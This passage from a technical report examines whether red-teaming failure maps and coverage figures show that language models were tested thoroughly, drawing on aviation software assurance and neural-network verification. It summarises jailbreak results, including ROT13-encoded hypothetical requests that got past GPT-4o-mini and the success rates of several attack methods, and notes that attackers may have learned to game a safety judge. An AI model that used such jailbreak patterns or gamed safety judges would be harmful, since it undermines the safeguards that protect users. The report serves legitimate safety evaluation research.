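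A search can also work less well against one model than another. Mitra mapped four models on the same grid and found different weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini refused direct requests but complied with hypothetical ones written in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with direct requests in the same cipher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave evasive answers to everything, and the judge scored them all 0.4. This may be the safest result, but MAP-Elites improves its attacks by building on the higher-scoring ones, and here they all scored the same. Mitra doesn't claim that a larger search would also fail.

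The kind of failure can matter more than the number. Riccio and Tonella trained a second version of their self-driving car on a single type of road. Both versions failed on some roads, but the second, poorly trained one failed on many realistic roads.

### Whether the search method matters

For finding failures, quality-diversity search wasn't worth the extra effort on Shihab and Afrin's grid. Random edits and trying every cell in turn both reached 48% failure coverage, against 40% for MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity method. In a rerun on the 54 evaluation problems, random edits only tied with MAP-Elites, but trying every cell still reached higher coverage.

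Shihab and Afrin accept this and don't claim that their search is better. They value the archive as an auditable record, because it sorts failures by type and lets others check which types the testers tried. This is a reasonable defence of the grid, but it doesn't favour MAP-Elites over other search methods, because a tester can run any search and sort the results into the same cells afterwards, as Munshi and colleagues did with their rival attack methods.

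The experiment also left little room for MAP-Elites to help. The grid had 25 cells and the budget was 45 tests per problem, enough to try every cell once with 20 tests left over. Reaching a cell was also easy, since the software only had to apply the right edit at the right strength. Quality-diversity search can help more when the grid is large and nobody knows how to produce a test for a given cell. On Munshi and colleagues' 625-cell grid for Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites found failures in 370 cells, while random search found them in 30.

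DeepHyperion's results fit this explanation. A tester can't directly specify a road on which the car will drift to a certain part of its lane. Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion and DeepJanus for ten hours each on the driving task. On the map of lane position and steering, DeepHyperion found failures in 53.4 cells on average and DeepJanus in about 5. On digits, DeepHyperion also found more failing cells than DeepJanus and DLFuzz, a tool that alters individual pixels. However, neither of the other tools was designed to fill these grids, and DeepJanus is designed to discard failures that resemble ones it already has. The study didn't include random search as a comparison.

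Two more recent systems support the same conclusion for language models. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trained several attacker models, each specialising in certain styles of attack, on a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 styles. Its system filled 96% to 98% of the cells on three target models. GFlowNets, a training method that rewards varied wording, filled 74% to 80% with the same number of evaluations.

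A filled cell in this study need not contain a failure, but the extra cells don't seem to hold weaker attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average severity per filled cell (QD-score divided by the number of filled cells) is about 0.7 for both methods. Wang and colleagues also had a different model reclassify the attack styles, and their system still did better. However, they did not rescore the harm. Llama-Guard-3 both judged harm and supplied the training reward, so the attackers may have learned to trigger that judge as well as to cause harm.

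*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changes Rainbow Teaming so that each cell can hold many prompts. On Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts and Rainbow Teaming collected 100, but Rainbow Teaming could store only 100. Keeping only the best prompt per cell gives a better comparison. On one set of starting prompts, 95.55% of RainbowPlus's attacks then succeeded, against 54.36% of Rainbow Teaming's. Both systems ran for 1,000 iterations, but RainbowPlus generated 20 candidates in each, so their budgets may not have been equal.

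Dang and colleagues also compared RainbowPlus with nine other attack methods on 400 harmful requests and twelve models. RainbowPlus succeeded on 81.1% of requests on average, compared with 77.2% for the runner-up, AutoDAN-Turbo. Almost all of that lead comes from one model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Without that model, the averages are 81.3% and 80.9%.

On GPT-4.1 Nano, where RainbowPlus had its lowest success rate, the order was reversed, with RainbowPlus succeeding on 6% of the requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 20.5%. The failures RainbowPlus found there are real, but a developer who had used it alone would have missed most of the requests on which the model could fail.

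## Coverage as a measure of thorough testing: lessons from software

A developer might cite a failure map to show that testing was thorough. Software engineers have argued over this kind of claim for decades, because they can measure coverage, the share of a program that their tests run. Aviation regulators expect this measurement for critical software on aircraft, and researchers have checked whether tests with higher coverage find more bugs.

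### Statements, decisions and conditions

The simplest measure is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run at least once. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, show how little it demands with two lines of code:

- if x > 1 and y = 0, divide z by x
- if z = 2 or y > 1, add 1 to z

One test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs both the division and the addition, so statement coverage is 100%. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the test would give the same result and would not reveal the mistake.

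Stricter measures are based on the program's logic. A decision is an expression that comes out true or false, such as "x > 1 and y = 0", and its conditions are the parts that "and" and "or" join. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out true in one test and false in another. For the decision "A or B", two tests achieve this if A is true in one and false in the other while B stays false. Those tests would also pass if the programmer had left B out.

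Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap. Besides decision coverage, it requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

Suppose a plane has panels on its wings that should rise only after landing. The software should raise them if the plane is on the ground (A) and either the pilot has pulled a lever (B) or automatic mode is on (C). The table lists every possible case, and its last column shows what happens if the programmer misplaces the brackets.

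| Test | A: on the ground | B: lever pulled | C: automatic mode | Correct: A and (B or C) | Faulty: (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false | false |
| 5 | false | true | true | false | **true** |
| 6 | false | true | false | false | false |
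| 7 | false | false | true | false | **true** |
| 8 | false | false | false | false | false |

To show that B matters in the correct version, a tester needs two tests that differ only in B and the outcome. The only such pair is tests 2 and 4, and the only pair for C is tests 3 and 4. For A, the tester can use tests 1 and 5, 2 and 6, or 3 and 7. The tester therefore needs tests 2, 3 and 4, plus either 6 or 7.

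MC/DC needs four tests here instead of eight, and the difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination takes about 69 billion, or 22 years of testing at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of five airborne systems that found two expressions with 36 or more conditions.

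Now suppose the programmer has written the faulty version and the tester runs tests 2, 3, 4 and 6. All four pass. They also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code, because the pairs 2 and 6, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4 show that A, B and C each affect the result. Coverage is 100%, but the software will still raise the panels in flight whenever automatic mode is on. With test 5 in place of test 3, the tester would have found the mistake at the same level of coverage.

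MC/DC can also miss a wrong threshold in a condition that compares numbers. If an output should switch on above an altitude of 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, even though the code might contain almost any threshold between them. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 instead. Both sets of tests satisfy MC/DC, so testers have to choose these values from the requirement.

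### What aviation asks of coverage

DO-178C is the main guidance that developers follow to get airborne software approved. It sorts software into levels by the harm that a malfunction could cause, and asks for more coverage at the higher levels. Level A software, whose malfunction could be catastrophic, needs MC/DC. Level B needs decision coverage, Level C needs statement coverage, and Level D needs no structural coverage at all. (Structural coverage is the general name for measures based on the code.)

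The order of work matters as much as the percentage:

1. Engineers write tests from the requirements, which state what the software should do.
2. They check that every requirement has adequate tests.
3. They run the tests and measure which parts of the code the tests did not exercise.
4. They find out why, and resolve each gap.

Hayhurst and colleagues, writing about the previous edition, DO-178B, list four possible causes of a gap. The tests or the requirements may be inadequate. The code may be dead, meaning it serves no purpose and nothing can reach it, or someone may have deliberately deactivated it in this version of the product. Each cause calls for a different response, and only some call for another test.

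Engineers who need another test have to write it from a requirement. They could raise coverage faster by reading the code and choosing inputs that reach the untested lines, but such tests cannot reveal a feature that the programmer forgot to write. People who work from the code also tend to accept its output as correct.

In the tutorial's example of this procedure, an output should be true if A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, but the programmer has typed B where A should be. The faulty code passes all four tests based on the requirement, but coverage analysis shows that the tests don't achieve MC/DC on the code as written. An engineer then goes back to the requirement to write the missing test and finds the error.

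DO-178C gives few reasons for its rules, so Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, tried to reconstruct the argument behind it. Holloway identified these claims about coverage analysis:

- It confirms that the tests based on requirements meet the guidance's criteria.
- It confirms whether those tests covered the code to the extent that the software's level requires.
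- It identifies unintended functions in the software.

None of these is a claim that few bugs remain. The third is the most ambitious. It relies on the idea that tests of the intended functions will probably not run code written for anything else, so that code will show up as a gap in coverage. This works when an unintended function has its own lines of code. Raising the wing panels in flight is also an unintended function, but the same line of code raises them after landing, and the tests covered that line fully.

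*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) later set out the whole argument as an assurance case. The main argument is that the software correctly meets its requirements. Structural coverage appears in a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the main one. Even a perfect main argument would establish only correctness. Holloway and Graydon point out that correctness amounts to safety here because DO-178C assumes that a separate safety process has already determined what requirements are needed to keep the aircraft safe.

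A coverage figure does little for an AI developer's safety argument without the rest of this structure. Nobody derived the prompts for the GPT-5-Mini map from a list of requirements, and no safety process established that answers below 0.5 on the severity scale are acceptable.

The choice of MC/DC for Level A was also partly a judgement. Holloway reports that the committee wanted to explore all the logic in the most critical software, accepted that this was impractical, and settled on MC/DC after experience with a similar approach on three aircraft programmes. The official rationale for statement coverage at Level C is only that it was "deemed satisfactory".

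Many developers doubt that MC/DC is worth the effort. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes a 1999 survey in which 74% of respondents said its cost was substantial or nearly prohibitive. But the paper also cites a case study by Dupuy and Leveson in which the extra tests needed for MC/DC found important errors that requirements-based tests had missed, at a cost not much above that of weaker coverage.

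### Do tests with higher coverage find more bugs?

A test can't find a bug in code that it never runs, so low coverage is a bad sign. It is harder to establish whether high coverage is a good sign.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. The suites had fixed sizes, starting at three tests each. They were judged by mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with a small change such as a reversed condition, and counts how many of these mutants cause a test to fail.

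Within each program, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of mutants caught was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the suites in exactly the same order. This strong correlation might only reflect the size of the suites, because a suite with more tests usually covers more code and catches more mutants.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of equal size, the correlation fell in every program. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and coverage type. Across the programs, the remaining correlation was typically low to moderate. They concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested parts of a program but works poorly as a quality target.

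They also counted only the mutants in code that a suite had run, to measure how thoroughly it checked that code. In HSQLDB, a database system, the correlation between this measure and coverage was −0.35 even before they controlled for suite size. Suites with higher coverage tended to catch a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran. A failure map can have the same problem if a search spreads its budget over many cells and tries only a few weak prompts in each.

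The study has limits. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the full set of tests missed was harmless and excluded it, which removed up to 35% of a program's mutants. Their test suites also rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a stronger relationship.

Six years later, Holmes co-wrote a paper that challenged the method. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature or untested code, not to reach a set number, and the suite grows as a result. If coverage improves a suite by prompting people to add tests, a comparison at fixed size removes much of the benefit it is supposed to measure.

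Chen and colleagues also point out that recording only whether a suite caught one particular bug limits how high a study's correlation can go. If 90% of the suites catch the bug, the correlation between coverage and detection can't exceed about 0.58 (assuming coverage is normally distributed), however closely the two are related. Researchers who apply the usual labels would call even the strongest possible relationship "moderate". This objection mainly applies to other studies, since Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of many mutants that each suite caught.

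In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues used 231 real bugs from open-source Java programs. They built test suites by picking tests at random and keeping only those that covered something new, then compared these suites with random ones of the same size. The suites built for coverage were more likely to catch the bug.

These results are compatible because coverage is useful for deciding which test to add next but much less useful for grading a finished suite. On a failure map, an empty cell is a sensible place to look next, but a map with more filled cells may not come from a better test. For instance, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites on GPT-OSS-20B but found half as many cells with failures.

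### When the tests learn from the bug

Language models now write many software tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the earlier work on 101,123 of these in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* Eleven models wrote tests for 318 Java methods, each of which had one version with a real bug and another with the bug fixed. A suite counted as catching the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

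When the models saw the fixed code, coverage was useful for comparing them. The correlation between a model's average branch coverage (much the same as decision coverage) and the share of bugs it caught was 0.861. It stayed about the same when Zhao and colleagues limited every suite to five or ten tests, so suite size doesn't explain it. This comparison has only 13 data points, and some models appear twice, with reasoning switched on and off.

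Among suites written by the same model, the correlation was mostly below 0.2. A likely explanation is that better models write tests that reach more code and check it more carefully. If so, coverage would help identify models that write good tests, but higher coverage would not make any particular suite better.

When the models were given the buggy code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. In one example, a method that should report whether two pieces of text are the same wrongly reported a difference if the program stored them in different formats. A model given this code treated the behaviour as intended and wrote a test that required the wrong answer. Such a test covers the faulty line and passes, but would fail once somebody fixed the bug.

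Coverage is therefore useful only if the tester has a reliable source of right answers that doesn't depend on the system under test. Under DO-178C, testers take the right answers from the requirements. On a failure map, they come from the judge, and if the judge fails to flag the harmful answers that the model gives, filling more cells only adds false reassurance. Munshi and colleagues reduced this risk by using two judges from different companies, although GPT-4.1, one of the judges, comes from the same company as GPT-5-Mini, one of the models tested.

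### When coverage becomes the target

A measure that is informative about ordinary tests may stop being informative once people design tests to score well on it. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They cut down suites that caught a known bug while keeping code coverage the same. The smaller suites were substantially less likely to catch the bug, since some of the discarded tests had added no coverage but had checked the right thing. When they instead made sure that each smaller suite caught the same mutants as the original, most of the smaller suites still caught the bug.

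In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) studied tools that generate tests specifically to satisfy a coverage criterion. Random suites of the same size often found as many faults as the tools' suites, and sometimes more. A tool that only needs to reach a line can use the most convenient input, and may not ensure that a mistake on that line would affect the output. Gay and colleagues got better results by generating tests at random and using coverage only to choose among them. These suites found up to 13.5% more faults than suites generated for coverage.

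Quality-diversity search is designed to seek coverage, and half of the mutations behind the GPT-5-Mini map pushed prompts along the map's axes. Adding a claim to be the system administrator can move a prompt into a new row even if the underlying request is not a serious test of the model. A stronger prompt may replace it later, but the replacement does not change the coverage figure.

High coverage from such a search mainly shows that the search worked as designed. Coverage measured on axes the search was not designed to fill would be better evidence of variety. For example, if the prompts behind the GPT-5-Mini map were also well spread over languages, topics and lengths, that would be informative because the search was not designed to spread them that way.

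### Counting neurons

Statement coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. The code performs much the same multiplications for every input, so a single prompt can run almost all of it. The network stores what it has learned in the numbers it multiplies, and researchers have looked for a way to measure how much of that learning a set of tests exercises.

*DeepXplore*, by Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), introduced neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and it produces a number, its activation, for each input. A test covers a neuron if the activation rises above a chosen threshold:

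neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates ÷ all neurons

DeepXplore looked for inputs that activated new neurons and also made several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, including images on which a self-driving system would steer into a guard rail. These errors don't show that neuron coverage made the search effective, because the search also looked for disagreement directly.

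Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test suites with different levels of neuron coverage and compared them in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Suites with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural, and produced predictions more skewed towards certain answers, so a developer who had used neuron coverage as a target would have ended up with worse tests.

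Part of the problem is that a neuron isn't much like a line of code. A programmer writes a line to do a particular job, and a test that runs it has some chance of revealing a mistake. A neuron may contribute to many behaviours, and an activation just above the threshold may have no effect on the output. Coverage can also approach its maximum after very few tests. If every input activated a random tenth of the neurons, 50 inputs would cover about 99.5% of them, and the remaining inputs, perhaps millions, could add only about half a percentage point.

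### Combinations of factors

Combinatorial coverage supports a stronger conclusion than the other measures, because it comes with evidence about what causes failures. A tester lists the factors that might matter, such as the browser, the operating system and the language setting, and gives each a few possible values. Then, for a chosen number t:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values that appear in at least one test ÷ all possible combinations of t values

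Testing every complete configuration of a program with ten on/off settings would take 1,024 tests. There are 120 ways to choose three of the settings and eight ways to set each trio, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Each test includes 120 of these, and 13 well-chosen tests are enough to include all 960.

Thirteen tests out of 1,024 are good evidence if failures in the program never depend on more than three settings, because any setting or combination that causes a failure must then appear in at least one of the 13. Without that condition, so few tests would normally be poor evidence.

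*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) uses failure reports from several kinds of software to examine how many factors real failures depend on. One or two factors were enough to trigger 97% of the failures in medical devices, 76% in a web browser and 70% in a web server. No failure in the data needed more than six factors.

The argument from combinatorial coverage to thorough testing therefore has premises that people can check:

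- The list includes every factor that matters.
- The chosen values represent the others well. An age limit of 18, for example, needs values on both sides of it.
- No failure depends on more than t factors.
- A combination that can cause a failure does so whenever it appears, and the tester notices.

A failure map with two axes can provide two-way coverage at most. If the Rainbow Teaming grid is full and every prompt is in the right cell, every risk category has been tested with every attack style at least once. Some failures depend on such a pair, like the hypothetical requests in cipher that got past GPT-4o-mini in Mitra's tests. If a failure also required the conversation to be in Welsh, a full grid could easily miss it.

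A developer could add axes, but 10 risks, 10 styles, 10 languages and 10 lengths make 10,000 cells. Combinatorial testing requires fewer prompts because they only have to cover every pair or trio of values, not every cell. These four axes have only 600 pairs of values, and each prompt covers six of them.

Kuhn and colleagues studied conventional software, so their limit of six factors doesn't automatically apply to a language model, whose response can depend on the exact wording of a long prompt. To find the limit for a language model, someone would have to take known failures, remove one feature of the prompt at a time, and count how many features had to be present together for each failure to occur. The last premise is also doubtful for a model that can answer the same prompt differently each time.

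### What kind of coverage a failure map measures

Of the two kinds of coverage in DO-178C, coverage of a failure map is closer to the check that every requirement has tests than to structural coverage, because the map's cells come from a person's description of what to test. It does resemble structural coverage in that both report a share of a finite list of items.

Hayhurst and colleagues explain why covering the requirements isn't enough. The requirements may leave out some of the software's behaviour, they may be too broad for the tests to reach every function, and the tests can't rule out functions that nobody asked for. A failure map has all three weaknesses. The axes may omit something important, a cell may contain many different behaviours, and the model may have learned behaviours that its developers never thought to include. Aviation engineers deal with the last problem by looking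 at the code. Neuron coverage was an attempt to do the same for neural networks, but the results of Harel-Canada and colleagues give little reason to rely on it.

Code coverage isn't completely objective either, because it depends on how the code is written. A programmer can write "exactly one of A and B" with a single operator or as a longer expression made from "and", "or" and "not". Hayhurst and Veerhusen show that three tests satisfy MC/DC for the short form, while the long form needs all four combinations of A and B. Splitting a long decision over two lines can also make MC/DC easier to satisfy without changing what the program does.

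Still, a tester has limited freedom to change the figure in software. Every line the software needs has to be counted, and leaving one out is an error that others can find by reading the code. On a failure map, a tester can remove an axis or merge cells, and the new grid is just as legitimate as the old one. Full coverage also means more in software, because 100% statement coverage shows that every statement in the program has run, whereas a full map shows only that each of the tester's categories has received a test.

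Developers can make a map's coverage more meaningful by copying the aviation procedure. They would choose the axes from a written list of hazards before the search began, so that nobody could adjust the grid to suit the results. Afterwards, they would explain each empty cell. Some cells may be impossible to fill, like dead code, and a filter may block others, like deactivated code. They would try to fill the rest with handwritten prompts or another search.

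The coverage figure for the GPT-5-Mini map was published without any such explanation of the empty cells. As evidence of thorough testing, it shows only that the search tried at least one prompt in each filled cell.

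## Why a coverage fraction does not bound the worst failure

Suppose a developer did more than try prompts in each cell, and proved that 95 of the 100 cells contain no dangerous prompt. At most five cells could then be dangerous, but any of those five could hold a failure as bad as the worst one the system had before testing began.

### One bad cell

Suppose a developer has proved that two chatbots, A and B, both have a severity of 0 in the same 95 cells of a 100-cell grid, where severity runs from 0 to 1. Chatbot A also has a severity of 0 in the other five cells, while chatbot B has a severity of 0 in four of them and 1 in the fifth.

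Coverage is 95% in both cases, but the worst failure is 0 for A and 1 for B. A formula that uses only coverage must give both chatbots the same limit. To be correct for B, that limit has to be 1, the top of the scale, so it rules nothing out. The same argument holds at 99% or 99.9% coverage, as long as at least one cell is uncovered.

Shihab and Afrin prove a similar result about repairs. The rule they refute is:

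worst remaining severity = (1 − share of cells repaired) × original worst severity

In one counterexample, every cell of the failure map is equally bad. The developer repairs 95% of the cells perfectly and leaves the rest unchanged. The worst failure is still as bad as it was before the repairs, no matter which cells the developer chose.

The rule holds on average in one special case, which is part of its appeal. If exactly one cell is bad and the developer repairs 95 of the 100 cells at random, there is a 5% chance of missing the bad one, so the worst remaining severity would average 5% of the original over many such repairs. In any single repair, though, the bad cell is either fixed or untouched. With three bad cells, the chance of missing at least one rises to about 14%. A real search also doesn't pick cells at random, and the cells it misses may be the ones where failures are hardest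 to find.

### What certified cells do bound

Certified coverage, the share of cells with a proven upper limit on severity, supports weaker claims. Let c be this share, let ε be the proven limit, and let U be the highest severity in the remaining cells. Then:

average severity ≤ c × ε + (1 − c) × U

share of cells with severity above ε ≤ 1 − c

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U

Shihab and Afrin prove this by splitting the cells into two groups. Each certified cell has severity at most ε, and each uncertified cell at most U. Averaging over both groups gives the first line. Only uncertified cells can exceed ε, which gives the second. The worst cell is in one of the two groups, which gives the third.

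Suppose a developer certifies that severity is at most 0.02 in 95% of the cells and knows nothing about the rest, so U could be 1. The average severity is then at most 0.069, and at most 5% of the cells exceed 0.02. Certifying 99% of the cells would lower the limit on the average to 0.03, but the limit on the worst failure would still be 1.

U has to describe the system after any repairs. Training a model to behave better in some cells can make it behave worse in others, so Shihab and Afrin take the worst pre-training severity outside the repaired cells and add the largest increase that training caused there. A developer who leaves out this increase is assuming that the repair made no other cell worse.

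The average in the first line counts every cell equally, so it isn't the average severity users encounter. It also depends on certified cells, and the GPT-5-Mini map has none. With c = 0 and U = 1, the three formulas allow an average severity of 1, failures in every cell, and a worst failure of 1.

### A grid with known severities

Shihab and Afrin also tested the tempting rule on an artificial 24 by 24 grid. They gave each of the 576 cells a known severity, generated from a few smooth bumps and a little noise, so that a few areas were severe and most were mild. They scaled the severities to a maximum of 1.

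MAP-Elites then explored the grid by moving between neighbouring cells. At several points in the search, Shihab and Afrin simulated a perfect repair by setting every cell found so far to 0.0167. The last column gives the tempting rule's prediction, plus 0.0167 because the repaired cells don't fall to zero.

| Tests run | Cells repaired | Worst remaining severity | Prediction of the tempting rule |
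|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Between 500 and 1,000 tests, the search covered another 27% of the grid, but the worst remaining severity did not fall. At 96% coverage, the worst remaining severity was more than ten times what the rule predicts. At 99.8%, only one cell was left, and its severity was about eight times the prediction.

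At 96% coverage, the first formula above limits the average severity to about 0.041, even though one cell had a severity of 0.616. A developer could truthfully report the low average and still mislead readers about the worst case.

This experiment used no AI model, so it doesn't show how the severity of a real model's worst failure would fall as coverage rises. But the rule still failed under favorable conditions, where each cell had one fixed severity instead of thousands of possible prompts, and each repair worked perfectly without side effects.

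### Adding distance

A limit on the worst failure must also cover the tests that nobody ran. One way to get such a limit is to assume that similar tests give similar results, and make sure every possible test is similar to one that somebody ran.

Shihab and Afrin state this precisely. They need a distance between any two possible tests, along with two numbers. The covering radius, r, is the largest distance from any possible test to the nearest test actually checked. The Lipschitz constant, L, limits how fast severity can change:

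difference in severity between two tests ≤ L × distance between them

If every checked test has a severity of at most ε, then:

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

The bound holds because every possible test lies within a distance r of some checked test with a severity of at most ε. Moving from the checked test to the other one can raise severity by at most L × r. Every possible test, including the worst, therefore has a severity of at most ε + L × r.

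If the measured severities may be wrong by up to ν, the limit on the worst case rises by ν. For example, if a judge can underrate the severity of a checked answer by up to 0.05, the limit rises by 0.05.

Consider a square whose axes both run from 0 to 1, like the grid of Munshi and colleagues, with 25 intervals on each axis. A tester checks one point at the centre of each cell. The cells are 0.04 wide, so the points farthest from a check are the corners of the cells:

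r = √(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028

If no check scored above 0.3 and the developer wants to claim that nothing exceeds 0.4, L × r can be at most 0.1. L must then be below about 3.5, so severity can change by no more than about 0.14 between the centres of neighbouring cells. If L were 20, the same checks would only rule out severities above 0.87.

The position of the unchecked cells matters more here than their number. Suppose the tester skips 25 of the 625 cells, so coverage is 96%. If the skipped cells are scattered through the interior and none of them touch, r is 0.04. If they form a five-by-five block in the middle, r is 0.12, the distance from the centre of the block to the nearest check. With L at 3.5, the allowance for untested points is 0.14 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, although coverage is the same.

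### The cost of more axes

Realistic tests vary in many more ways than the two dimensions of a square. With 25 intervals per axis, a grid has 625 cells in two dimensions and 9,765,625 in five. Checking each cell of the five-dimensional grid once would take about 650 times the 15,000 queries that Munshi and colleagues ran on GPT-5-Mini.

Even that many checks would give a weaker guarantee, because the corners of a cell are farther from its centre in five dimensions. The radius would grow from 0.028 to 0.045. A tester would need 40 intervals per axis, or 102 million cells, to bring it back to 0.028.

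Arranging the tests better can't remove this problem. *Making good grids* (LaValle, 2020) treats the same question for robot motion planning. If distance means the largest difference on any one axis, placing a point at the centre of each grid cell makes the radius of the largest untested gap as small as possible. Even then, keeping that radius fixed takes exponentially more points as dimensions are added.

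Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles in simulation use the term "dispersion" for the covering radius. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe it as the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. They note that it is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be too pessimistic, since a single remote gap determines its value.

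Their survey therefore also gives an average version. The tester lays a grid of n points over the space, with spacing δ, and finds the distance dⱼ from each grid point to the nearest test:

coverage = 1 − average of [min(dⱼ, δ) ÷ δ]

This is easier to compute but no longer measures the worst case. If the tests land exactly on 95 of 100 grid points, coverage is 95% whether the other five are scattered or form one large gap. The formula caps every distance at δ, so a grid point far from any test counts the same as an untested point next to a tested one.

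Star discrepancy, another measure in the survey, is the largest gap, over all the regions, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the total volume. For example, a region with 20% of the volume and 5% of the tests has a gap of 15 percentage points.

A set of tests with low discrepancy also has low dispersion, but the reverse need not hold, as LaValle (2020) explains in *Relating dispersion and discrepancy*. With distance again measured on the worst axis, and discrepancy measured over rectangular boxes, the relation in d dimensions is:

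dispersion ≤ discrepancy^(1/d)

A discrepancy of 0.01 guarantees a dispersion of at most 0.1 in two dimensions and at most 0.4 in five. In a space 1 wide, a dispersion of 0.4 leaves very large gaps.

These measures are still useful for choosing tests. Chen, Kuo and Liu used discrepancy and dispersion to select software tests and found that the resulting tests were more evenly spread and better at detecting failures. A tester also needs L to turn a small dispersion into a limit on severity.

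That premise is easy to leave unstated. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) defines coverage as the number of different tests verified as safe, divided by the minimum number required. Each tested scenario has a "coverage volume", a surrounding region that the test is assumed to represent. The paper describes this assumption as optimistic. The ratio can support a worst-case claim only if severity cannot rise much within that region, and L × r measures how much it can rise.

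### Guarantees for image classifiers

Researchers have obtained guarantees of this kind for neural networks that classify images. An image is a list of numbers, one or more per pixel, so the distance between two images is easy to define. The researchers also studied the network's confidence in its answer, a number the network computes without a separate judge.

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, considered all the images that someone could make from an original by changing pixel values in steps of size τ, up to a set total change. Their guarantee uses two properties of the network. One is its Lipschitz constant, ħ. The other is ℓ, the smallest change in confidence that can accompany a change in the network's answer. They prove that if

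τ ≤ 2ℓ ÷ ħ

and none of the stepped images changes the answer, then no image in the region does. An image that falls between two steps is at most τ ÷ 2 from one of them. Its confidence therefore differs by less than ħ × τ ÷ 2, which is at most ℓ and so too little to change the answer.

This argument works when only one pixel value varies. The theorem measures distance by adding up the changes to all the values, so if n values vary together, an image in the middle of a gap can be n × τ ÷ 2 from the nearest checked image. The steps would then have to be n times smaller.

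The number of images to check is the larger obstacle. Wicker and colleagues estimate that a complete search would involve roughly 1,000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) states for small images. In practice, they ran a search that stops after a set time. Such a search can find real failures, but finding none doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, reduced the number of checks by choosing each one in the light of the results so far. On a single axis, suppose two neighbouring tests at positions a and b gave the results w(a) and w(b). If K is a valid Lipschitz constant, the highest possible value between them is:

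(w(a) + w(b)) ÷ 2 + K × (b − a) ÷ 2

With results of 0.1 and 0.2, a gap of 0.04 and K = 3.5, nothing in between can exceed 0.22. To find the overall maximum, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Compute this limit for every gap between neighbouring tests.
2. Run the next test in the gap with the highest limit, at the point where that limit could occur.
3. Recompute the limits on both sides of the new test.
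4. Stop when the highest limit is close enough to the highest result found.

The method runs few tests in gaps that cannot contain the maximum. Ruan and colleagues extend it to several dimensions by nesting one search inside another.

One example used a small image of a handwritten zero, which the network recognised with 99.95% confidence, and let eight of its 196 pixels take any value. The network's lowest confidence in the zero was 74.36%. Even with the method's error tolerance of five percentage points, no setting of those eight pixels could make the network choose another digit.

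This is a worst-case guarantee, but it applies only to eight chosen pixels of one image. Ruan and colleagues tested seven networks on 20 images, with four groups of eight pixels, and no network was safe in every case. For one network, changing eight pixels in an image of a nine could reduce the confidence to 1.8%. The problem quickly becomes harder as more pixels vary, although its difficulty doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

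Ruan and colleagues could calculate a valid K because they had the network's weights. Each layer has a limit on how much it can magnify a change in its input. For a layer with tanh activation, this limit is the norm of its weight matrix, a measure of how far the matrix can stretch an input. The product of all the layers' limits is a valid K for the whole network.

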